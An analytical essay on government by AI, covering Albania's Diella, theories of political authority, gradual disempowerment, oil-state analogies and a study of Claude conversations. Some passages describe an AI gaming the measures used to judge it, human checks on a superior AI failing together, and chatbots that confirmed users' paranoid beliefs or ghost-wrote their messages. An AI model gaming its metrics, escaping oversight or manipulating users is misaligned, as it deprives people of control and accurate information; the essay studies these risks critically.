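Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the system, Diella, began as a chatbot in January 2025. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, put it in his cabinet. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reported that Diella would manage and award all government contracts that private companies bid for. Rama said this would make public tenders "100% free of corruption",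 according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025).

The case for Diella's appointment was based on results. On 18 September its avatar told parliament, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function", according to DW. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes.

Rama has since described a much smaller role for Diella. In a speech marking the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, he said that the competent commission would continue to make the final decision, using information from Diella. He also promised that people could audit every step. A system that only supplies information to a commission is at the mildest level on the scale of reduced human control, and governments have used software this way for years.

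Diella has probably not done even this much. The procurement law, as amended in 2024, allows AI to help draft tenders, support electronic auctions, suspend tenders when someone complains and monitor contracts. But Brojka's enquiries suggested that the government's information agency, AKSHI, would buy a different system for these tasks. She calls the announcements about Diella political communication that borders on public relations, and finds no support for the claim that AI will reduce corruption. In August 2026, IntelliNews described Diella's work on tenders as still in the future and reported that the government had not fully explained how Diella would do it.

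Charter97 reports that in December 2025, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said Diella had improved the efficiency and impartiality of procurement decisions. Their assessment came only three months after Diella's appointment and is hard to reconcile with Brojka's account. They may have been crediting Diella with the effects of wider reforms. In his anniversary speech, Rama also praised new training for officials and the transfer of purchasing from individual ministries to a central body. Both changes could reduce corruption without AI.

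Responsibility for Diella is clear in politics but not in law. DW reports that Rama is directly responsible for the AI minister, so Albanians who dislike what it does can vote against him. But Brojka points out that the procurement law doesn't specify which institution would be liable if an AI system went wrong, so a company that lost a contract because of a faulty assessment might not know whom to sue.

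On 16 December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced the findings of an investigation into AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, and two senior officials were placed under house arrest, Tirana Times reports. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but as of August 2026 they had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

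Diella was meant to be a minister that nobody could bribe, but the people who choose its data, write its instructions and maintain its servers might still take bribes. Brojka adds that an AI trained on past tenders could learn to favour the companies that won them corruptly, and would then make the same favouritism look objective.

None of this has ended the project. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on the investigation for Diella's first anniversary. A week later, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Tirfax News reported that he had once promised AI would power 95 per cent of the procurement process by 2026. In November 2026, 24 Orë's *Rama* still described procurement run entirely through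 AI as an aim. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

Diella's first year provides almost no evidence of how people react to good decisions by AI. A poll of Albanians would mostly measure their opinion of Rama and his announcements. The case does show that a government can easily claim credit for AI decisions before an AI has made any.

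### Whether people get used to AI decisions

People who had dealt with an AI tax office for ten years might feel differently from the British respondents. Half of those respondents finished the survey within six and a half minutes, and the AI they read about was imaginary and modest by the standards of late 2026. A more capable system could offer much greater benefits and so win more trust. But officials would find it harder to check and replace, and warnings about such problems turned the British respondents against AI.

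Wuttke and colleagues think that familiarity could reduce support, which they call "failure by success". A government introduces AI, and people are pleased because the service improves. The government then uses AI more widely and loses the staff who could do the work without it. Eventually, people notice that they can no longer understand, contest or reverse its decisions. The warnings in the experiment were meant to simulate what people would learn at that stage. But people may react differently to a risk they live with than to one they read about. Most people know that planes can crash, but they still fly because their past flights were uneventful.

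Research on simpler systems suggests that people can lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it work. In experiments published in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues, people chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Having some control seems to make mistakes easier to tolerate, and people would lose that control if they handed decisions over to an AI entirely.

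None of these studies shows that familiarity makes people more willing to accept government by AI, but they can't rule it out either, since that would require following the same people through years of dealing with an AI service. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people can be reluctant to question familiar systems, so even if acceptance grew, it might reflect only that reluctance. A government could test this by keeping a human office open beside the automated one, equally quick and free to use, and counting how many people still went there.

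## Whether better decisions give a right to rule

Suppose a government kept a human office open beside its automated one, and after ten years almost nobody used the human office because the AI's decisions were plainly better. The public would approve of the AI on good evidence. But a few people would still want a human official, and everyone else's approval does not settle whether the AI has a right to decide for those few against their wishes.

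### The case that competence is enough

The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that nobody, including a majority of voters, has a basic right to power over other people. He thinks only good results can justify such power, and he counts respect for people's rights among those results. He therefore sees democracy as a tool, worth keeping as long as it works better than the alternatives. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, cites Arneson for the view that the right to exercise power comes from competence alone. On that view, if an AI reliably produced better results, people would have no right to stay in charge.

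The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent government. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. The defendant has a strong complaint, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar one when ignorant or irrational voters impose a government on them. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about his work, reports his conclusion that epistocracy, or rule by the well-informed and rational, would at least be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

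A right to a competent jury doesn't entitle anyone to the best jury in the country. Likewise, if a human government is good enough, the existence of a better AI gives nobody grounds for complaint. But the standard for competence could rise. A surgeon who operated today as surgeons did in 1900 would be guilty of malpractice. Similarly, once AI had made some errors easy to avoid, a ministry that kept making them might count as incompetent.

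### Raz's test

Joseph Raz's version is more cautious because it applies to each person and each subject separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his main principle, the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to follow the reasons that already apply to them better by treating the first person's directives as binding and trying to obey them than by acting on those reasons directly. The directives themselves don't count among these reasons, since otherwise any order could justify itself.

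Raz added an independence condition, which limits the thesis to cases where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that meeting both conditions is not always enough, because other moral considerations may matter.

A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, risks a stroke if her dose is too low and serious bleeding if it is too high. The right dose depends partly on her diet and her genes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her own guesses would keep her blood in the safe range 40 per cent of the time, a doctor's doses 65 per cent and an AI's 80 per cent. She already has reason to avoid strokes and bleeding, and she will do so best by following the AI. Hardly anyone thinks choosing one's own dose is more important than avoiding a stroke, so the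 AI also meets the independence condition.

Raz also held that a directive replaces the subject's own judgement instead of adding to it. If the AI prescribes 3 milligrams and the patient's hunch is 5, she shouldn't compromise on 4. The AI's prescription already takes into account the facts behind her hunch, so counting them again would probably make the dose worse.

Suppose a country discovers oil, and its citizens have to choose between a stronger army, better pensions and a fund for their grandchildren. An AI might forecast the effects of each choice far better than any minister. But deciding what kind of country to be is more like choosing one's friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes government psychologists who could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose for himself. If it is more important that Alf chooses his own friends than that he has better ones,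 the psychologists have no authority over him, however good their record.

Medicine and politics both involve technical decisions and decisions about aims. Setting an interest rate to meet an inflation target is like setting a dose, and deciding whether to spend one's last months on chemotherapy is like setting a nation's aims. On Raz's theory, authority also varies from person to person, so a pharmacologist may have no duty to follow advice that binds her neighbour. For such reasons, Raz doubted that any state has all the authority it claims. An AI that passed his test for drug doses and air traffic would have authority only in those two areas, and would have to pass the test again for any other.

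### Useful advice and the right to be obeyed

An AI that passes Raz's test may still lack a right to rule. Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would do better by following all her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore her, but he doesn't owe her obedience. Raz could reply that people are free not to pursue wealth, or that managing one's own money matters for its own sake. He also argued that people can have a duty to follow an authority even if it has no right to their obedience. If so, an AI that passed his test might be able to impose duties on people but have no standing to demand that they comply.

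Thomas Christiano gives an example that is more awkward for Raz's thesis. George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run one of their weapons factories because he knows he would do the job worse than anyone else they might appoint. He can best slow production by taking the job and following their orders. Raz's thesis therefore seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over George, which is absurd. Nathan Adams suggests adding that an authority must be trustworthy and must recognise its responsibility for its power over others. An AI would then need more than a good record to have authority.

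A. John Simmons would explain this by saying that usefulness can justify having an institution but can't give it rights over a particular person. Those rights require some relationship with the person, which Simmons thinks only consent can create. Amnesty International does valuable work, but it can't demand dues from people who never joined. Simmons also imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory by force and then governs it justly. Most people would say the annexing state had no right to rule there. An excellent AI government that nobody had agreed to would be in much the same position.

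One reply is that people may be reacting to the violence and injustice that real annexations bring. Another is that states differ from charities. Someone who wants to protect human rights can choose between Amnesty and other organisations, but a country needs a single set of rules about property and crime, so treating others justly means obeying whichever body sets them. This second reply gives people a reason to obey their current government, but not to replace a tolerable one with an AI, because the country already has a body that sets the rules.

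Simmons's own position is hard to accept in full. Hardly anyone has consented to the state they live under, so he concludes that existing states lack legitimacy too. Anna Stilz does not require each person's consent, but she thinks a government must in some way reflect the judgements and priorities of the people it rules. Otherwise much of their lives may come to seem "hostile, threatening, and completely beyond one's grasp". Wuttke's British respondents felt something like this when they read about efficient AI offices that nobody could challenge.

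### Expertise that others can reasonably doubt

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But he rejects the inference that those people should be in charge, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He debated this with the economist Bryan Caplan, who was more sympathetic to giving experts extra power. Estlund's best-known question to an expert who claims the right to rule appears in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

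Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view. Economists may well understand trade better than other voters, but a reasonable citizen could suspect them of a bias nobody has yet identified. That possibility is enough to defeat their claim to rule, even if the suspicion is wrong.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's standard came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. Caplan is right that majority rule also needs a defence. Part of Estlund's defence is that equal votes give people less to object to, because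 they do not rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's.

Brennan avoids the fallacy by making a weaker claim, his anti-authority tenet, which holds that incompetence is a good reason to deny someone power. He does not claim that competence entitles anyone to it. His argument may therefore justify removing bad rulers, but it cannot show that AI, or anyone else, should replace them.

Estlund's standard might not exclude AI forever. No reasonable person doubts that a calculator multiplies better than they do, and an AI's skill at forecasting epidemics could become just as hard to deny. Objections unrelated to skill, such as Governor Moore's religious objection, would remain. An AI could meet Estlund's standard only if everyone who shared Moore's objection counted as unreasonable.

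In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues against rule by experts in a way that does not depend on who is reasonable. He claims that citizens of a diverse society normally have either no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over all of them. A pacifist and a retired general might each make better political choices with an AI's guidance, but they would probably not have reason to follow the same AI.

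### A kind ruler over equals

Christiano's objection starts from the fact that people who share a country disagree about justice, and any of them may be mistaken or biased. He argues that the fair response is to give everyone an equal say, and that anyone who overrides the result treats the others as inferiors. People must also be able to see that the system treats them as equals, so it would not be enough for a ruler to give everyone's interests equal weight in private. Christiano thinks only democracy makes this equal treatment visible despite their disagreements.

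Arneson and other critics ask why visible equality should come before other kinds of justice. If an AI could end child poverty and an elected parliament would not, the children might reasonably care less about how equal the voters were. Christiano answers that people have a fundamental interest in seeing that their society is just. That is plausible, but it does not show that this interest outweighs all others.

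Supporters of AI could also argue that an AI ruler would place no citizen above another, because all of them would be equally powerless. But somebody would have to give the AI its aims, and those people would have had far more say than anyone else. Even if nobody had this advantage, being equally powerless would not give citizens an equal say.

Christiano's theory still allows many uses of AI in government. On this theory, the elected legislature has authority in its own right, while the executive and the courts are largely instruments for carrying out and limiting its decisions. An AI tax office that answered to parliament could therefore be acceptable, but replacing parliament with an AI would not be.

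Philip Pettit objects to domination, which he defines as being subject to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all his life, but he is not free, because the master could stop him at any moment. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this idea to AI and argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Pettit does not object to government as such, because he thinks citizens can avoid domination by the state if they share control of it equally.

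Lazar doubts that domination is the right thing to worry about. He argues that nobody can remove every possibility of interference and that trying to would be undesirable, so it makes more sense to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. By that standard, an AI that was extremely unlikely to mistreat people might threaten their liberty less than an erratic human government does. Engineers might build an AI that could not act against people's interests, which would make it unlike any master. But if people had no control over what the AI counted as their interests, much of Pettit's objection would remain.

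Lazar nevertheless denies that competence alone gives anyone the right to rule. He thinks that those who hold power must use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it, and that meeting one requirement does not make up for failing another. He calls the second requirement "legitimacy" and the third "proper authority". In his view, people living under a wise and kindly dictator would have good reason to remove him "just because he's a dictator".

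On Lazar's account, proper authority comes from democratic authorisation, which has to be public. Suppose a town secretly chooses 100 residents as litter wardens and keeps no record of their names. When a warden orders a passer-by to pick up a can, the passer-by cannot tell the warden from any other stranger. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the wardens authority.

Lazar assumes that the authority to govern needs democratic authorisation, which Arneson would reject. But Lazar also gives a reason to value understanding how one is governed. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope may get lucky and do well, but they direct their own life less than someone who makes the same choices for reasons they understand. A nation that followed an inscrutable AI would likewise direct itself less, even if the AI's success owed nothing to luck.

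Lazar accepts that a good enough end can outweigh these objections, provided no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. An AI that took charge of hospitals for a month to stop a deadly epidemic might meet this standard. The case would be much weaker for an AI that ran the country permanently because it was somewhat better at governing.

### Consent from people who cannot leave

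Supporters might answer that people had consented to AI rule by continuing to live under it. Locke made a similar argument about states, and David Hume replied with the example of a man carried onto a ship against his will. The man can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea, so staying on board does not show that he consents to them. Someone who dislikes their government today may be able to move abroad, but moving would not help if every country had handed power to the same AI.

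Consent can be binding even when the alternative is terrible. Soldiers who surrender to save their lives are bound by their promise to stop fighting, and people who buy health insurance because they fear illness still owe the premiums. But both make an explicit commitment, while the man on the ship has only stayed aboard. Simmons thinks silence can count as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to object, and the consequences of objecting are not too severe.

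Whether silence counts as consent also depends on who makes the proposal. If the chair of a company's board proposes a meeting and no member objects, the board has agreed to it. Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer swinging in and making the same proposal, in which case the board's silence commits it to nothing. Similarly, an AI company that announced a handover could not claim the public's consent just because few people objected.

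Hume's argument is of limited use to opponents of AI rule because he did not think government needed consent. He thought people should obey because government benefits the public and depends on their obedience. His ship example undermines the claim that people have agreed to AI rule, but not the claim that its results justify it.

### Checking the record

Anyone who defends AI rule by pointing to its results has to know what those results are. As Placani explains, Raz likewise held that a body has authority only if its subjects can know that it meets his two conditions, since otherwise they would be right to obey it only by chance.

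People don't have to understand an AI's reasoning to recognize that it makes better decisions. A chess player can learn that a program is better by losing to it, without knowing why it made any of its moves. But a chess game has a clear result that both sides accept, which government decisions often lack.

Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled, and that an AI far more capable than people would break this assumption. Its policies might change a country so much that nobody could estimate how the country would have fared without them. It could also predict which measures people would use to judge it, and influence those measures. If people judged it by hospital waiting times, for example, it could shorten them by making referrals harder to get. People could look for a better measure, but deciding whether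 a measure captures what they care about might require abilities they lack.

Existing experts are easier to check. Legislators may not follow a central bank's models, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. Rost expects such checks to fail together under a vastly superior AI, because they all depend on someone being able to judge the AI's performance.

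Rost seems to build this conclusion into the premises, by assuming an AI beyond human understanding and then finding that people can't oversee it. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much of an AI's work people would be unable to check. They could still count road deaths, for example, even if they couldn't understand how the AI reduced them. Rost also distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow. If an AI's reasoning were only hidden, the problem would be much less serious.

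A common reply is that people rightly trust doctors whose judgement they can't check, and would rather have a treatment that works than one somebody can explain. Lazar answers that patients have good grounds for this trust. Trials show whether treatments work, and in a well-run health system doctors generally want what their patients want. By contrast, when a judge jails a defendant because a program predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody can find out what he would have done if released. Patients can also refuse treatment or ask another doctor, while people under an AI with the final say couldn't refuse its decisions or turn to another decision-maker.

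The comparison with doctors therefore supports AI authority where outcomes are measurable and people agree on the goal, as with warfarin, but it offers little support for letting an AI choose the goal.

### Who decides what counts as better

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares letting experts in ethics choose an AI's values with letting the people affected choose them. Reasonable people disagree deeply about values and have no agreed way of finding out who is right. Whoever chooses may therefore impose their values on people who reasonably reject them.

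Experts could try to allow for the disagreement, for example by giving each moral theory a probability, multiplying it by an action's value under that theory, and adding up the results. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to close a town's hospital and spend the money on pensions. It gives a 60 per cent probability to a theory on which closure is worth +10, and 40 per cent to one on which it is worth −20. The total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the hospital stays open. If the probabilities were 70 and 30 per cent, the total would be +1 and the hospital would close. Somebody has to choose those probabilities and put the two theories on a common scale, and the townspeople may disagree about both.

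Asking the public does not remove the problem. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example in which seven voters rank three options. The table applies this example to a choice about public money.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cuts |
| 2 | Schools | Tax cuts | Hospitals |
| 1 | Tax cuts | Schools | Hospitals |

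If the option with the most first choices wins, the money goes to hospitals. If each voter instead gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, schools win by 9 points to 8. Both rules are defensible, and an AI that knew every voter's ranking would still need a reason to choose one over the other. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that there is no single collective will for an AI to discover. They think AI could help people understand one another's opinions, but that its summaries should not be binding.

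Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and keeping several AIs with different values available. An assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Having several AIs to choose from works for shopping but not for criminal law, because people can't each choose which criminal laws apply to them.

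The philosophically competent AI that the commenter on *AI 2040* hoped for might know the right answer to such questions, if there is one. But people who could not recognise the answer as right would have to take the AI's word for it, and Estlund could still object that knowing the right answer does not give the AI a right to rule.

### What the arguments rule out

Most of these arguments count against giving AI the final say over a society, but they allow limited authority that people can take back.

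| Argument | Final say over a society | Limited authority that people can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Raz's two conditions | Excluded where people should decide for themselves or can't judge the record | Allowed where AI does better and people can tell |
| Simmons on consent | Excluded for anyone who has not consented | Excluded for anyone who has not consented |
| Estlund on expertise | Excluded while reasonable people could reject it | Allowed if all reasonable people could accept it |
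| Christiano on equality | Excluded | Allowed under an elected legislature |
| Pettit on domination | Excluded | Allowed if people share effective control |
| Lazar on proper authority | Excluded, except perhaps in an emergency | Allowed with public authorisation and proper procedures |

The table omits Hume's ship because the example rules out only a bad argument for consent. Simmons's view is the most restrictive, but it also implies that nearly every human government is illegitimate. Christiano, Pettit and Lazar give the most direct reasons against a permanent handover, because they object to people losing their say, which better decisions do not restore.

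Someone who agrees with Arneson that only results matter will not find those reasons decisive, but they still need evidence that the results would stay good after a handover. Ten years of excellent decisions by an AI that people could switch off would be weaker evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't than of how it would behave while they still could.

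## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of the power to withdraw consent

Suharto resigned after fourteen ministers refused to serve in his new cabinet, and Sheikh Hasina fled once most of the soldiers in Dhaka had stopped holding back the crowds. Both relied on people who could refuse to help them rule. Where elections are unfair, people can withdraw consent mainly through strikes, unpaid taxes, protests and mutinies. The threat of such refusals also gives a government that loses a fair election a reason to leave.

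*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could take these levers away even if it never rebels and nobody plans a coup. A company replaces its accountants because AI is cheaper, and an army replaces its pilots because a rival army already has. Each decision may be sensible, but after enough of them, people can withhold little that a ruler would miss.

### Votes and being needed

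Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep governments and markets working for them in two ways. Explicit control consists of deliberate attempts to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control comes from the institution's need for people, and it works even if nobody is trying to steer the institution.

"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates implicit control with a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. Autocrats are under similar pressure. Even without elections, they need tax revenue, skilled workers and soldiers, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

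Many explicit controls depend on implicit ones. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a tax boycott hurts a government only if the government needs the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

### The economy, the state and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better than people at those other tasks too. Wages would then shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Firms that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that did not. Young people would stop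 training for work they expected AI to take, and employers would then need AI even more.

In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people get richer from shares or government payments but have less and less say in economic decisions. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities even as the economy booms.

The state depends on people for money, force and law. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies would depend less on its citizens' prosperity. Automated police would not hesitate as the junior officers in Bangladesh did, and AI surveillance might identify the organisers of a protest before it began. AI might also draft laws so complicated that people needed AI to understand them. Yet Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a state could look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient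 services.

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This protection was never complete, and it would weaken further if AI systems wrote, recommended and increasingly read most of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists are flourishing while their cultures have little influence on the states around them.

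The argument is less well supported for culture than for the economy. One cultural example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies can now easily imitate it. This shows that something an AI produced can spread through human culture and back into AI, but Sydney did little harm.

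### How one loss leads to another

These parts of society can correct one another, as when a state regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can also be harmful. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies that grew rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that made further replacement easier.

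Attempts to solve one problem can also make another worse. Suppose AI takes half of a country's jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, and the government could try to silence critics by threatening to stop their payments. A government that censored AI-generated propaganda to protect culture would gain power over what its citizens could read.

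*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of the process, because culture shapes the values by which people govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is the claim, which is far from settled, that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. When Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, they found no clear change in political polarisation. The wider argument doesn't depend on culture coming first, since the process could just as well begin with jobs.

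### An illustration in numbers

A simple model shows why being needed matters. Suppose a ruler, human or AI, goes on providing schools, hospitals and safe streets for as long as

c < w + v + qL

Here c is the cost of these services, w is how much the ruler cares about people's welfare for its own sake, and v is the value of people's work to the ruler. q is the chance that people will remove the ruler if they withdraw their support, and L is what the ruler would lose if removed.

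The numbers in the table are invented. All except q are in billions of dollars a year. The services cost 100, w is 30 and L is 200 throughout. As AI takes over more work, including police and military work, v and q fall.

| Stage | v | q | qL | w + v + qL | Do the services continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 60 | 20% | 40 | 130 | Yes |
| Some automation | 45 | 15% | 30 | 105 | Yes |
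| Extensive automation | 15 | 3% | 6 | 51 | No |
| Complete automation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 30 | No |

With complete automation, only w remains. A ruler with a w of 120 would still provide every service, while this ruler would pay only for those that cost less than 30.

Other changes could help people. If AI cut the cost of the services from 100 to 25, even this ruler would keep providing them. A richer economy would also make the ruler's position worth more. If L rose to 2,000, a 3 per cent chance of removal would be worth 60, enough to keep the services going under extensive automation. So even a small threat can protect people when the ruler has much to lose, but such a ruler would also have more reason to spend money on surveillance to reduce q to zero.

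The model leaves out much, including laws, foreign rivals and disputes among the rulers, and it treats the services as all or nothing. But it separates two losses that are easy to confuse. People lose their security when the services depend on w alone. They lose the power to withdraw consent when q reaches zero, and a ruler's generosity doesn't restore it. If w were 120 and q were zero, they would be in the position of Pettit's slave with the kindly master.

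### Oil states

Governments funded by oil are the nearest precedent for governments that don't need their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because much of their income is rent that foreigners pay for a resource few citizens help to produce. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI able to replace workers would give governments and companies similar incentives. If their income came from AI, they would get no return on educating people or supporting the unemployed. An earlier essay that became part of the series, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that such AI would also entrench whoever already held power.

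Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the powerful will not necessarily stop caring about ordinary people if they lose the incentive to. In the model, v and q can fall to zero while w stays high.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the effect of oil on democracy in 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured dependence on oil by exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of the economy. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and how democratic the country had been five years before. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy than it otherwise would have. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. That contrast fits the argument about AI, because farming employs many people, and most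 of the money goes to them or to private landowners before any reaches the state.

Ross considered three explanations:

- **The rentier effect.** The government taxes people lightly and spends freely, so they make fewer demands. It may also use the money to stop independent groups from forming.
- **The repression effect.** The government can afford larger security forces.
- **The modernisation effect.** The country gets richer without producing the educated, specialised workers whose bargaining power helps to bring about democracy elsewhere.

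He found at least limited support for all three. Accounting for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on people and companies reduced the measured effect of oil by 17 per cent. Accounting for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent, but the evidence that such spending hinders democracy was weak. Taxes and military spending therefore seem to explain only a small part of the effect.

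Oil states may also differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did so, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this objection central. They compared countries with themselves using data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of the 53 resource-reliant countries they studied had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

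Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. No country produced 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, so more than half of the period provided no evidence about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it, and the gap remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time.

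They also criticised the count of 53 countries. Most of those countries did become more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same period.

Oil seems to have protected dictators only once the money went straight to the state, and this timing is some of the best evidence for the comparison with AI. But the evidence comes from about three decades, and researchers still disagree about oil's effect on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income. Ross (2013), however, wrote in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

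There are also large exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Ross's estimates suggest that oil harms democracy less in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people that had no oil, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

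People in less democratic countries are not always worse off. Most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor when oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per head, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait give their citizens free health care and many well-paid government jobs. Their rulers may do this partly because they care about their citizens, and probably also because they fear being overthrown. When protesters were overthrowing presidents in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and jobs. In the model's terms, he acted as though q was well above zero.

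Even a government with enormous oil revenues needs people to pump the oil and guard the palace. Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and cut off much of the Shah's income, a few months before he fell. An AI that ran the wells and the army would not depend on workers in this way. If we reason from oil states, we may therefore underestimate what complete automation would do to q. We may also be too pessimistic about the future, because AI might make hospitals cheaper to run, while oil only pays for them.

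### Evidence from people's use of AI

People's work is still valuable, so researchers can't yet observe what happens when governments and companies no longer need it. They do have evidence about how AI affects individual users.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-step scale, and on a test set more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one step of a person's.

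Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot every day, 76,000 of them would still carry that risk. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

In some of the worst conversations, the AI told users they were right to think someone was spying on them. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and advised how many hours to wait before replying. Some people regretted sending what the AI had drafted and said things like "it wasn't me".

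The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Moderate and severe risks became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because new Claude models had come out shortly before, because people had become more willing to confide in the AI, or because more vulnerable users had begun leaving ratings.

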